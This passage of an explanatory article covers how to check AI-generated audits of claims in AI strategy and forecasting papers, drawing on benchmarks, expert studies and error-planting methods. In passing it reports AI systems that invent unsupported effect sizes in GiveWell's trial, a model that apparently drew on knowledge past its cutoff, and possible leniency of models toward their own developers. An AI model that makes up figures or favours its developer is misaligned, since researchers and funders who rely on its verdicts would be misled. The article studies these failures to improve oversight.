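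Almost all of this evidence concerns events a few weeks or months away. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) treats it as an open question whether good calibration would extend to vaguer, long-range questions such as when human-level AI will arrive. The range of topics is also narrow. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) points out that tests using questions from forecasting platforms can cover only the events those platforms listed.

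AI progress may be especially hard to forecast. Alexander argues that both human and AI forecasters underestimate it every year, although some experts he consulted don't think there is a special problem. Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI trends, reviewed forecasts for 2025 and found one large miss. The median forecast for Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark, was 20 percentage points too low. Epoch's reviewer guessed that this was because some forecasters hadn't extrapolated the existing trend and many expected AI companies to avoid reporting high scores that would attract scrutiny. If an AI forecaster shares these habits, it will flag an accurate forecast of fast progress as an error.

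### Forecasts that depend on a decision

Strategy papers are mostly about what would happen if someone acted, which is harder to forecast. According to Alexander, FRI tested AI systems on conditional forecasts about a year ago and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. The experts he spoke to expected gradual improvement but thought AI still trailed the best people.

Even an accurate conditional forecast can give the wrong advice. Suppose that governments are more likely to pass a licensing law if they see warning signs of an accident. The numbers are invented:

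| | Chance | Law passes | Accident with law | Accident without law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning signs | 30% | 80% | 20% | 30% |
| No warning signs | 70% | 10% | 3% | 5% |

The law reduces the risk in both rows. But most of the cases in which it passes are the dangerous ones, so the chance of an accident given the law is

(0.3 × 0.8 × 0.20 + 0.7 × 0.1 × 0.03) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 16%

while the same calculation without the law gives 7%. An accurate conditional forecast would therefore make the law look harmful. An audit could mark "accidents are more likely if the law passes" as supported and mislead everyone who reads it as a claim about the law's effect.

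An AI forecaster can reduce this problem by making a separate forecast for each combination of circumstances, which would take people far too long. Nobody yet knows how well this works, but FRI is testing it with a clone of the strategy game *Civilization*, where researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what happens.

### When the answers leak into the test

Waiting for real events is slow, so researchers often test forecasters on questions whose outcomes are already known, which they call backtesting. The outcome can leak in if it appears in the model's training data or if a search returns a page written afterwards. A search today for news of a strike in 2025 will probably also return reports of how it ended. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) cites evidence that telling models to forget later events doesn't make them forecast as if they had never known about them.

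For BTF-2, Liptay and colleagues saved about 10,000 web pages for each question when they asked it, and the agents could search only those pages. FutureSearch explains that this makes the test repeatable and keeps agents from finding the outcomes through search. To exclude models that might have learned the outcomes in training, Liptay and colleagues compared only models whose training data ended before October 2025. When they tried Claude Opus 4.7, whose training data runs to January 2026, it appeared to use later knowledge.

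A small leak can matter a great deal. On BTF-3, Opus 5 scored 0.120 and Opus 4.8 scored 0.132. If Opus 4.8 had simply known the outcomes of 9% of the questions and given them perfect forecasts, its score would have fallen to

0.91 × 0.132 = 0.120

and the gap would have vanished. Opus 5's training data runs to May 2026, the same month as some of the questions, so FutureSearch looked for signs of leakage. The model got none of five questions about sports and other events in May right. It was no better on questions close to its training cutoff, made fewer near-certain forecasts than most other models, and based its biggest wins on sources from before the questions' dates. These checks make leakage unlikely, though more recent background knowledge may still have helped it search.

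Audits of old forecasts have the same problem. An audit run today on a paper from April 2025 will find METR's newer doubling time and may mark the seven-month figure as an error, although it was the best estimate available to the author. The auditing system should use only sources from before the paper's release to judge whether it was reasonable when it came out, and the newest sources to decide whether to rely on it now.

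### Right facts, wrong forecast

Liptay and colleagues also had expert forecasters read the reasoning of the Opus 4.6 agent on 130 questions where it had done badly, either in absolute terms or compared with FutureSearch's own stronger forecaster. The experts judged most of the forecasts high quality and found significant errors of strategic reasoning in 24. That proportion isn't an error rate for AI forecasts, because the sample contained only bad results, the team kept only the errors that the agent repeated in a second run, and nobody checked the forecasts that were right for the wrong reasons. Still, a check of the agent's citations would have missed many of the errors the experts found.

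One question was whether the EU would adopt another act on its nuclear sanctions against Iran between mid-October and the end of 2025. It had adopted acts in February, April, July and September. The agent twice gave a 95% chance of another, but the EU adopted none. FutureSearch's *History doesn't repeat itself as often as LLMs think* explains that the September package met a legal deadline that the series had been building towards. The agent had found this and even noted that the package might reduce the need for further action, but it followed the pattern anyway.

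The pattern alone didn't justify 95% either. If four acts in nine months had come at random, the chance of at least one more in the next two and a half months would have been

1 − e^(−2.5 × 4/9) = 67%

To reach 95%, the agent had to assume both that the acts would continue and that they would come at regular intervals. An audit would correctly mark the claim that the EU had amended the sanctions every two to three months as "supported", but it would also need to check whether the reason for the pattern still applied.

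In a second case, a Nigerian university union had threatened an indefinite strike. The agent estimated a 72% chance of a new strike lasting at least a week, relying heavily on the union president's statement that the next phase would be "total and there will be no going back". The quotation was accurate, but he had also said that the union would meet before deciding. The agent noted this during its research but left it out of its final analysis. FutureSearch's stronger forecaster, which treated the threat more as a bargaining move, estimated a 30% chance, and there was no strike. Forecasts about AI often rely on similar statements, such as a company's promise to pause training if a model becomes dangerous. An audit can confirm that the company made the promise, but the forecast depends on whether the company will keep it.

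Missing considerations are the hardest errors for an audit to catch. The agent gave a stalled Brazilian environmental bill a 30% chance of passing, mainly because the legislature had repeatedly scheduled votes on it and never held them. It ran 17 searches on the bill's number and progress but none on COP30, the climate summit Brazil was about to host. The bill passed 12 days before the summit opened. An audit of the agent's reasoning would have no row for the summit, because the agent never mentioned it.

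FutureSearch also describes four forecasts in which the agent worked out the right answer, found the right precedent, and then gave a probability that contradicted its own reasoning. An audit can catch this by recalculating the forecast from the stated steps, but not by checking each step against a source. In other forecasts, the agent considered only the most extreme version of an outcome, explained why it was unlikely, and gave the same low probability to milder versions that would also have counted. In a strategy paper, it would be the same mistake to conclude that an AI catastrophe is unlikely just because AI is unlikely to cause human extinction.

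The model that finds the best evidence for an audit may not be the best at deciding what that evidence means. When the agents did their own research, Opus 4.6 beat Gemini 3.1 Pro, 0.131 to 0.143 (lower is better). When Liptay and colleagues gave both models the same research summaries and no search, Gemini won, 0.141 to 0.153.

### The expert survey that asked something else

People can misread evidence in ways that a citation check won't catch. In its report on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a group of AI experts it surveys, FRI wrote that the average expert saw a 23% chance that the world in 2030 would most closely match a "rapid" AI progress scenario. Anyone who quoted this figure and cited the report would have passed an audit, because the report contained almost exactly that statement.

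But FRI had asked the experts something else, as titotal, a blogger on the Effective Altruism Forum, explained after another user, Yarrow Bouchard, spotted the mistake. Three questions are easy to confuse:

- How likely is rapid progress?
- How likely is the panel to choose "rapid" as the best description in 2030?
- What share of the panel will choose "rapid" in 2030?

FRI had asked for the share, described it in a footnote as a probability about the panel's choice, and reported it in the main text as the chance of rapid progress. The answers can be very different. Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a probability p, and expects a share a of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and a share b to choose it if it doesn't. The best answer to FRI's question is then

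p × a + (1 − p) × b

In titotal's example, the expert puts the probability of rapid progress (p) at 23%, and expects 49 of 57 panellists (86%) to choose "rapid" if it happens and 13 of 57 (23%) if it doesn't. The expert's best answer is then about 37% (titotal gives 35%). An answer of 23% could reflect very different beliefs. An expert with the same view of the panel would give that answer if they thought rapid progress had almost no chance. An expert who expected only half the panel to recognise rapid progress, and nobody to choose it by mistake, would give it if they thought the chance was 46%.

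Readers therefore can't infer from the published number what the experts believed about AI. Some of them probably answered the simpler question anyway, and at least one said he had. FRI corrected the wording after titotal raised the problem. It also gave a sensible reason for the unusual question. People may disagree in 2030 about whether progress was rapid, but FRI can count the panel's votes and score the experts' forecasts. FRI added that the error had little effect on the report's five main findings, and titotal accepted this as a fair point. Still, this was one of only a few questions about AI progress in general, and the one many readers would be most likely to quote.

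A checker could have caught the mistake only by comparing the report's sentence with the questionnaire, where the question is three and a half pages long. A checker that read only the report would have found a perfect match. Any claim about what experts think carries the same risk, because a summary of a survey is already somebody's interpretation.

### What research organisations have found

GiveWell, a charity evaluator that directs hundreds of millions of dollars a year, had one AI system review the recent literature on a health programme and a second compare the results with GiveWell's internal analysis. The second system drafted 20 to 30 criticisms and selected its best 15. About 85% of the criticisms were unlikely to affect GiveWell's conclusions or were based on misunderstandings, and AI didn't help filter them out. GiveWell later guessed that about 30% had become relevant, but it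 hadn't retested this systematically.

The systems also invented effect sizes. For example, they would suggest without any solid basis that a problem could reduce a programme's cost-effectiveness by 15–25%. A strategy team should watch for this in particular, because a made-up percentage can go straight into a forecasting model and look like a research finding.

Even so, the exercise was useful. For syphilis treatment, the AI output included several studies that GiveWell's researchers hadn't known about. It also raised the possibility that untreated partners might reinfect patients, which could matter a great deal to the programme's value. It added little on bed nets, which GiveWell had already studied thoroughly. Researchers spent about 75 minutes reviewing the output for each programme. If each review covered 15 criticisms, an 85% failure rate would leave about two useful ones, or one for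 every 33 minutes of review. At a 70% failure rate, it would take about 17 minutes to find each one. Spending that long to find a missed study seems worthwhile on a new subject, but not on one the team knows well.

RoastMyPost, a tool for reviewing blog posts and research documents, splits a post into chunks and checks each one separately, so it can criticise a claim without seeing the argument for it. One user complained that it kept criticising his introduction for leaps of logic that he justified later in the post, although it also found two real mistakes. QURI's *Announcing RoastMyPost* describes the tool's false positive rate as "significant" but gives no figure.

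Another user's post quoted *AI 2027*, a scenario about the near future of AI with a fictional company called OpenBrain. The fact checker claimed that he thought OpenBrain was real, and it misdescribed one of the scenario's endings. The fallacy checker, which had no web search, said that GPT-5 and Grok 4 didn't exist. A newer model with search would probably avoid that last mistake. But scenarios and thought experiments are common in writing about AI strategy, and a checker that reads them in pieces can easily mistake an assumption for a factual claim.

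The strongest recent models still fall short on whole research tasks. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Epoch AI tested six models on tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although they are about equal on Epoch's index of benchmarks. On research tasks, the models tended to keep their first attempt and had trouble identifying the most important findings, which an audit's summary also has to identify.

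Audits are still worth using mainly because they are fast and can cover many claims. In the BTF-2 tests, an Opus 4.6 agent cost about $0.55 per question, and a typical agent took five or six minutes and read 5 to 20 pages in full. If checking a claim takes a similar amount of work, an audit of 200 claims would cost about $110 and could finish within minutes if the agents ran at the same time. A person who spent 20 minutes on each claim would need 67 hours. Few strategy papers get nearly that much checking, so in practice the alternative to an imperfect audit is often a careful look at a handful of claims. Finding one outdated doubling time or one missed study can be worth many times what the audit cost.

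### Judging AI companies and AI risk

AI companies build the models that carry out these audits, and many claims in strategy papers are about those companies. A model could be too lenient on its own developer, or too harsh because training led it to overcorrect for apparent bias. Training could also push its verdicts on AI risk in either direction. No published study seems to have measured either bias in claim-by-claim audits, so it is unclear whether either exists.

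The closest evidence on how a model treats factual claims about its developer is indirect. Epoch AI found that models preferred their own output to better human work. In the smoothing study, GPT-5 seemed more lenient toward an OpenAI model than toward other companies' systems, though this could be chance.

The bias would be fairly easy to measure. A researcher could invent documents about an AI company, ask a model to check claims against them, then repeat the test with only the company's name changed. Suppose the name changes the verdict in 20 of 200 pairs. If the model had no bias, about half of those changes would favour the model's developer. A split of 15 to 5 or more uneven would be reasonable evidence of bias, because it would occur by chance only about 4% of the time. The documents have to be invented because real companies behave differently, so a different verdict might be correct.

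The choice of sources can favour a company even if the auditing model is unbiased. Often the only detailed account of an AI model's safety tests is the developer's own, so a claim that the model passed them rests on the word of an interested party. Forecasting companies have the same conflict of interest. FutureSearch's forecaster ranks first on BTF-3, FutureSearch's own benchmark, where the other eight entries are general AI models, not rival forecasting systems. On the same page, FutureSearch lists its best bot as 32nd of 588 entries on ForecastBench and second of 284 in Metaculus's summer tournament for bots. An audit that checked only the BTF-3 ranking could mark "FutureSearch has the most accurate AI forecaster" as supported, with a working link and a high confidence score.

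## How people should check an audit before relying on it

Having an expert review an audit helps only if experts are good at spotting wrong verdicts. The best evidence comes from the DeepFact study, in which Huang and colleagues hid 143 claims with known answers among the sentences that PhD-level specialists were checking. The reports answered the specialists' own questions in their own fields, and the specialists had to pass a hidden test to receive full pay. Working alone, they judged 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly, although they reported high confidence. They then reviewed verdicts and evidence from progressively stronger AI checkers over three rounds, and their accuracy rose to 80.4%, then 85.3% and finally 90.9%.

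The paper also breaks down who corrected whom. The totals match the first of the three rounds, in which the checker was a general research agent running on GPT-4.1:

| Expert alone | AI checker | Expert after review | Share of hidden claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 44.8% |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 22.4% |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 13.3% |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 11.2% |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 5.6% |
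| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 2.8% |

The AI checker was right on about 73% of the claims, and the reviewed judgments were better than either the expert's or the AI's alone. When the expert was right and the AI was wrong, the expert kept the right answer about five times out of six (13.3% of all claims, against 2.8% where the AI misled them). But when both were wrong, nobody found the mistake. If both gave the same wrong answer in those cases, about one in five of the verdicts they agreed on was wrong.

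The rise to 90.9% is less impressive than it looks. Because 120 of the 143 hidden claims contained planted errors, a person who called every claim unsupported would have scored 84%, which is better than the experts did after the first round of review. Some of the gain could therefore come from the experts growing more suspicious, and the figure is a poor measure of how often they rejected sound claims. The experts also reviewed the same claims in each round, and the paper describes no control group that took a second look without AI, so extra time may have helped too. The study supports reviewing AI verdicts on research facts, but it didn't test forecasts, because the researchers told the experts to avoid questions about the future.

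### When citations and verdicts mislead readers

Other experiments, mostly with members of the public, are less encouraging. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, showed search answers to a representative sample of 4,927 US adults. Adding reference links to AI-written answers made people trust the answers more, and invented links raised trust as much as valid ones. Participants who trusted the answers more spent less time evaluating them.

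By contrast, highlighting passages by how sure the AI was lowered trust. The paper concludes that this happens whether the AI's confidence is high or low. But both versions of the highlighting marked some passages as low-confidence, so the experiment can't show how people react to a column in which nearly every score is 95%.

Trust and accuracy are different, and *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2023) measured accuracy more directly. In the study, 2,159 Americans answered questions about 40 political headlines, half of them true. Some saw fact-checks from ChatGPT 3.5, which correctly rejected 18 of the 20 false headlines but confirmed only three of the 20 true ones. It labeled four true headlines false and gave uncertain verdicts on the other 13.

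On average, these fact-checks did not significantly change how well people told true headlines from false ones. But belief in true headlines that ChatGPT had called false fell by 13 percentage points, and belief in false headlines that it was unsure about rose by 9 points. Readers of an audit could similarly take "inconclusive" as a weak form of "supported".

Fact-checks written by people improved discernment by 18 points, but comparing them with ChatGPT's is unfair. The human fact-checks were right about every headline and commented on the publisher's reputation, while ChatGPT, which had no web search, gave the right verdict on only 21 of the 40. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (2026) used a live chatbot and recent headlines, and its results were more favourable to AI, although wrong verdicts still changed people's beliefs.

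Seeing an AI answer can also stop people from admitting they don't know. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, asked people about obscure visual details in films and arranged for the AI's answers to be wrong. In their first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the time, and people who could consult it declined 6% of the time. In a later experiment, access to AI lowered the share of correct answers from 28% to 10% and raised average confidence from 30 to 76 out of 100. Paying people for correct answers and charging them for wrong ones helped only a little. The effect was just as strong when the advice appeared automatically, which is how verdicts appear in an audit table.

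The DeepFact specialists may have done better because of how they worked as well as their expertise. They judged each claim before seeing the AI's verdict, received its reasons along with the verdict, and knew the AI could be wrong. *AI Watchdog* (2026) summarises earlier research finding that over-reliance fell more reliably when people had to commit to a judgment before seeing the AI's than when they were given explanations. However, three measures of this general kind failed in a study of 373 people assessing the risk of violence in psychiatry. Judging first takes little effort and is worth doing for the claims that matter most, but it doesn't guarantee an independent judgment.

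### Mark the decisive claims before reading the verdicts

It is better to start by listing the decisive claims in the audited text, because the rows marked "contradicted" stand out in a table of 200 verdicts but may concern unimportant claims. Huang and colleagues used a five-point scale that helps identify the decisive ones. A claim gets a 5 if removing it would break the report's logic, and a 4 if it is key evidence for one of those claims.

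Changing a number in a forecast and recalculating is a more precise test than removing a claim. The earlier forecast of when AI models will reach a time horizon of one working month shifts by nine months with the old doubling time instead of the current one, so the doubling time belongs on the list. So does the assumption that the trend will continue. If the author never states that assumption, a person has to add it, because the audit won't have a row for it.

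US intelligence agencies have a similar rule. *Analytic Standards* (2015), the Office of the Director of National Intelligence directive usually called ICD 203, tells analysts to state an assumption explicitly when it is the "linchpin" of an argument and to explain what would follow if it were wrong.

The person checking should then write a provisional verdict for each decisive claim before looking at the AI's. "I don't know" is an acceptable entry, and writing it down makes it harder for them to forget they were unsure once they see a confident verdict.

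People should also check decisive claims first because attention fades. In a pilot for DeepFact, annotators concentrated well on the first several claims and then got worse. They were also slower and less accurate when a report was slightly outside their specialty, even if both were about language models. A forecaster who knows the compute literature may therefore need a colleague to check a decisive claim about export law.

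### Open the primary source for each decisive claim

*Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study in which participants opened at least one source only 22–28% of the time. In the paper's own experiment, 208 people evaluated AI fact-checks with the evidence available in the same window, and most said the evidence was the most useful information they had. Participants used the evidence less when the AI also gave a written explanation.

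An audit should therefore put the relevant passage from the source beside each verdict, so that readers can check every row quickly. For the decisive rows, someone also has to open the source and read the summary, the methods and any list of limitations, because the passage may leave out a condition stated elsewhere, such as METR's 50% success rate.

When the stakes are high, two people should check the audit separately. Medical researchers already work this way when they combine the results of many studies. Buscemi, Vandermeer and colleagues describe the recommended method in *Comparison of single versus double data extraction*. Two reviewers independently extract the data from each study, then resolve their differences by discussion or with a third person. A faster alternative is for one reviewer to extract the data and another to verify it, but this tends to leave more errors. A person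 who reads an audit's verdicts and looks for mistakes is using the faster method, with the AI as first reviewer.

*Double data extraction was insufficient for minimizing errors in evidence synthesis*, a randomised trial with 100 postgraduate students, found that even the full method leaves mistakes.

### Search for contrary and newer evidence

Opening the source lets a checker confirm that the audit describes it correctly, but the source itself may be outdated or wrong. For each decisive claim, the checker should also look for later versions, corrections, critiques and failed replications. Useful searches include the author's name with the current year, and the dataset's name with "error" or "reanalysis". For METR's doubling time, the author search would find the November 2026 update, and the dataset search might find ErnestScribbler's reanalysis.

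AI checkers are weak at noticing missing information. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) tested several AI models and two commercial review tools on ten psychology papers containing 100 planted errors. Seven errors went undetected by every system, and all seven were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. A person who knows the subject should therefore consider what evidence they would expect to see in the table and search for it.

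No source could settle some decisive claims, such as "oversight gets harder as models become more capable". For these, the checker should write down the best argument against the claim and, as ICD 203 requires, name the observations that would change the judgment. One might be that overseers caught as many of a strong model's mistakes as a weak model's on equally hard tasks. If nobody can name such an observation, the claim is being used as an assumption, and the checker should label it as one in the record.

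### Trace repeated sources to their origin

Several pages that repeat one press release provide little more evidence than the press release alone, so the checker should follow each source's citations back to the original measurements or interviews. The checker can't rely on an AI to give copies less weight. *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (2026) found that, across 13 models, a source's popularity changed the models' answers more than its reliability did, though both effects were small.

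A respected publisher's name also doesn't show where a claim came from. GPTZero, a company that sells AI detection, investigated a report by the accounting firm KPMG on how businesses use AI. According to Engadget's *A report on the benefits of AI*, GPTZero found that only five of the report's 45 citations accurately pointed to real sources, and the *Financial Times* verified the inaccuracies. The Decoder's *KPMG fabricated AI case studies in a report* explains that the report described AI projects at the bank UBS, Britain's National Health Service and other organisations, all of which disputed the claims.

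An audit of a strategy paper that cited KPMG on UBS could have found the matching sentence in KPMG's report and marked the claim "supported". A checker who looked for UBS's own account would have had a good chance of catching the error. GPTZero's chief executive also warned that people and AI systems recycle such errors because consulting firms' reports carry so much authority. A search then returns several apparently separate sources that repeat the same error.

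### Plant claims with known answers

A checker's accuracy on a benchmark may not carry over to the text at hand. The researcher can measure accuracy on that text directly by planting errors in a copy before the audit runs, which isn't possible if somebody else has already finished the audit. The researcher adds claims with known answers to the copy and keeps a list of them so that none gets into the final version.

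Suppose the text has 200 real claims and the researcher adds 20 with errors. The checker flags 14 of the 20, a catch rate of 70%. It also flags 40 of the real claims, and a person who reviews those flags confirms that 30 are real errors. If the planted errors are as hard to spot as the real ones, the estimated total is

30 / 0.70 = 43 real errors

so about 13 real errors remain among the claims that passed.

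This estimate is rough. Catching 14 of only 20 planted errors is compatible with a true catch rate from about 46% to 88%, so between 4 and 36 errors could remain. Planting 100 errors would narrow the range a lot but take five times as long.

The difficulty of the planted errors matters even more. Changing 3.6 months to 36 creates an error that nearly any checker will catch. It is better to copy the mistakes that real reports contain, such as an outdated figure, a dropped condition, reversed cause and effect, or a result credited to the wrong paper. Given Litvak's result, some should be omissions. If the original text is online, the checker may spot a change by finding the original sentence, which would make its catch rate look too high.

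In *To Err Is Human* (2025), an AI checker caught 60% of 90 mistakes that the researchers had inserted into AI papers. In a separate set of 60 papers, it flagged 316 possible mistakes, and people confirmed 263 (83%) of them. Dividing 263 by 0.60 gives an estimated 438 mistakes in those papers, so the checker probably missed about 175, or three per paper. The 83% confirmation rate is good, but it doesn't measure how many mistakes the checker missed.

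The researcher should also plant some claims that are known to be true, but not too obviously true. A checker that flags everything would catch all 20 planted errors, and the researcher would discover the problem only by seeing it flag the true claims too.

### Sample the rows that nobody has checked

Suppose that ten claims in the same 200-row audit are decisive, 40 others have flags, and a person has checked all 50. The other 150 rows passed. The researcher picks 60 of them with a random number generator and compares each claim with its source.

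Suppose all 60 are sound. If 5% of such claims were wrong, the chance of drawing 60 without finding an error would be

0.95⁶⁰ = 4.6%

so the researcher can say with 95% confidence that the error rate among these rows is below about 5%. A shortcut for samples with no errors is to divide three by the sample size, and 3/60 is 5%. Because 60 is a large share of 150, the limit here is actually a little lower, at five wrong rows, or about 3%.

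Now suppose that six of the 60 are wrong. The best estimate of the error rate is then 10%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 4% to 20%. For the 150 rows, that means about 15 wrong rows, with a range of 6 to 30. The estimate from the planted errors was 13, so the two estimates would be close.

If the checker had found no errors in the sample, the two methods would have conflicted. With 13 wrong rows among the 150, a random sample of 60 would miss all of them only about once in a thousand times. The most likely explanations would be that the planted errors were harder to spot than the real ones, which made the estimate of 13 too high, or that the checker missed some errors.

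The result depends on that person's own accuracy. The DeepFact specialists got only about 60% of the hidden claims right when they worked alone, and most of the hidden claims contained errors. If the person checking the sample notices only 60% of the errors, finding none in 60 rows puts the error rate below about 8%, not 5%. Planting a few errors in the sample would show whether the person is missing them.

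A checker needs to choose rows at random. Picking claims that look interesting or have low confidence scores may turn up more errors, but those results can't be used to estimate the error rate for the remaining claims. The checker can review those rows too, as long as the results are kept separate.

Sampling is also unsuitable for checking decisive claims. An error rate below 5% is reassuring for 150 background facts, but the one number the forecast depends on could still be wrong.

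### Record what was checked, and separate likelihood from confidence

A verdict without a date soon becomes misleading, as the doubling time did. For each decisive claim, the record should include the version of the source, the date someone read it, the AI model and settings, and anything nobody checked. In *Collecting data*, a chapter of the handbook for Cochrane reviews, Li, Higgins and Deeks (2024) recommend archiving data in a form others can use later. An audit with such a record takes much less work to update, because the next person needs to recheck only what has changed.

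The record should also state likelihood and confidence separately rather than combine them into a single percentage. ICD 203 distinguishes between likelihood, which is how probable an event is, and confidence, which is how good the basis for that judgment is. It sets seven bands for likelihood, so "likely" always means 55–80% and "very likely" means 80–95%. It also bans analysts from putting a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. The National Intelligence University explains that questions from senior readers showed they were confused when an assessment combined the two.

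Two forecasts can have the same likelihood but very different confidence. One person might give a 60% chance that a company will release a model by June because it has met that schedule in six of the past ten years, while another might say 60% after reading one anonymous post. A single new report should move the second forecast much more than the first.

GRADE, the system that Cochrane and many medical guideline groups use, is a more detailed way to rate confidence. Reviewers rate the certainty of all the evidence on each outcome as high, moderate, low or very low. Evidence from randomised trials starts as high, and evidence from observational studies usually starts as low. Reviewers then lower the rating if the studies are badly designed, disagree with each other, give imprecise results or address a somewhat different question, or if unpublished results seem to be missing. They can raise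 it for a few reasons, such as a very large effect.

GRADE lowers its rating of evidence that addresses a different question from the one being asked. This rule would affect much of the evidence in alignment research, such as experiments that use a weak model in place of human overseers. An audit could use the rule without adopting the rest of GRADE, which is better suited to assessing the effects of treatments than claims about future technology.

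An invented record for the forecast of a one-month time horizon might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decisive claim | The doubling time will stay near 3.6 months until late 2027 |
| Does the source support the inputs? | Yes, for the current rate on largely software tasks at 50% success |
| Likelihood | Roughly even chance (45–55%) |
| Confidence in that judgment | Low, because the recent trend is short and depends on one organisation's tasks |
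| What would change it | A new METR estimate, or a clear slowdown in spending on compute |
| Source and date | METR's November 2026 post, read in full on December 5, 2026 |
| Not checked | How METR timed the human professionals |

### When a second AI helps

Asking another model to repeat the audit is the cheapest extra check, and its value depends on whether the two models make different mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured this on tasks where AI judges chose the better of two responses. They convert a panel of judges into an equivalent number of independent ones with

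n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. Ten judges built from small open models had a correlation of 0.21, which made them worth about 3.5 independent judges. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were much more accurate, but their correlation was 0.56, so the three were worth only 1.4.

Those three come from different companies, so switching suppliers doesn't solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer share more errors, but so do accurate models in general. Even a different kind of AI judge may not help much. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a judge built differently.

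Suppose two models each give the wrong verdict on 16 of 200 rows, which is about the error rate of the three strong judges. If their mistakes were independent, both would be wrong on about one row. With a correlation of 0.56, both are wrong on nine or ten. They disagree on about 13 rows, and a person who checks those rows will find six or seven of the first model's 16 mistakes. The person will miss the rest because both models gave the same wrong verdict. This calculation assumes that there are only two possible verdicts and that the correlation is the same for fact-checking as for comparing responses.

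Agreement between AIs is therefore weak evidence that a claim is correct, but disagreement is a good guide to which rows a person should check. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026), experts checked 100 claims that an AI verifier had accepted, without being told its decisions, and found five errors. The errors were in three of the 11 claims that a second AI had disputed (27.3%) and two of the other 89 (2.2%). The first rate is very uncertain because it is based on only 11 claims, but the gap is wide enough to act on.

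Taking a majority vote among models is less useful. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but the models that were wrong usually chose the same wrong answer. Voting helped slightly with Hossain and colleagues' three strong judges, whose majority was right 93.3% of the time on one dataset, compared with an average of 92% for the individual judges.

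Pooling works better when the aim is to find errors. The best single system caught 71 of Litvak's 100 planted errors, and all the systems together caught 93. But someone then has to review every flag that any system raises. Litvak didn't count false alarms, so it is unclear how much extra work this would be.

A second AI can also review the first one's verdicts. When Huang and colleagues gave an AI its own verdict and another checker's, with the reasons for both, its final decisions were more accurate than the other checker's. This was true for every pairing they tried, including when the weaker model reviewed the stronger one. They concluded that the available evidence, rather than the reviewer's skill, limited accuracy.

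A second model checking an audit should look for new evidence instead of reassessing the old evidence. A good way to do this is to hide the first audit's verdicts and sources from the model and ask it to find the strongest case against each decisive claim.

### What checking costs and how much to do

DeepFact-Eval cost $1.16 per claim with GPT-4.1, or $232 for 200 claims. Checking claims in groups of ten cut the cost to $0.21 per claim but lowered accuracy. Prices for a given level of performance have since fallen, so the AI's share of the cost is now small.

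Having people check claims is much more expensive. Building the DeepFact benchmark took over 400 hours of expert time for 944 claims, or about 25 minutes per claim. The experts earned about $30 an hour on average, so checking 200 claims at that pace would take about 85 hours and cost about $2,500. The first pass, without AI, took 65.5% of the expert time spent on the test claims. The first round of reviewing AI verdicts took only 21.1%, because the experts could concentrate on the disputed claims. That round also produced the largest gain in accuracy.

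Checking only part of a 200-row audit might take this long:

| Task | Rows | Minutes per row | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the source for each decisive claim and search for contrary and newer evidence | 10 | 45 | 7.5 |
| Review the other flags | 40 | 5 | 3.3 |
| Check a random sample of the rest | 60 | 10 | 10 |
| Write and score the planted errors | 20 | 5 | 1.7 |
| **Total** | | | **22.5** |

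Five minutes per flag matches GiveWell's pace if its 75-minute reviews each covered 15 criticisms. The other times are guesses, and a single decisive claim could easily take a day. By these estimates, the whole check takes about a quarter of the time needed to check every row, and a third of that time goes to the ten claims that matter most.

Whether a particular check is worthwhile depends on what a mistake would cost. A check pays for itself if

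cost of a mistake > cost of the check / (chance the claim is wrong × chance the check finds out)

A 45-minute check by someone paid $100 an hour costs $75. If the claim has a 10% chance of being wrong and the check would find the error 80% of the time, the check is worth doing when a mistake would cost more than about $940. That makes it worth checking a doubling time used to justify a million-dollar grant, where a mistake could cost far more, but not a date in a background paragraph.

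Checking a decisive claim more thoroughly can keep improving the chance of finding an error. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested an AI reviewer on financial drafts that each contained one wrong figure, and limited how many figures it could look up. The reviewer caught none of the errors with no lookups, 32% with one, 48% with three and all of them with nine. After the first lookup, each additional one raised the detection rate by an average of about eight or nine percentage points, with no sign of a decline up to nine. Real claims are harder to check because nobody can list everything that might be wrong with them, but the result suggests that people shouldn't stop after one quick look.

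For a private note or an early draft, it may be enough to check the sources of the three or four most decisive claims, which takes an afternoon. A published forecast also needs a review of the flags and a random sample of rows. Finding no errors in thirty sampled rows would indicate an error rate below about 10%, which is adequate for background facts. Advice to a government or a large funder justifies the whole procedure, with two people judging the decisive claims separately before either sees the AI's verdicts. Showing by sampling that the error rate of the remaining rows is below 1% would take about 300 rows without an error, so it is simpler to check every row in a table of 200.
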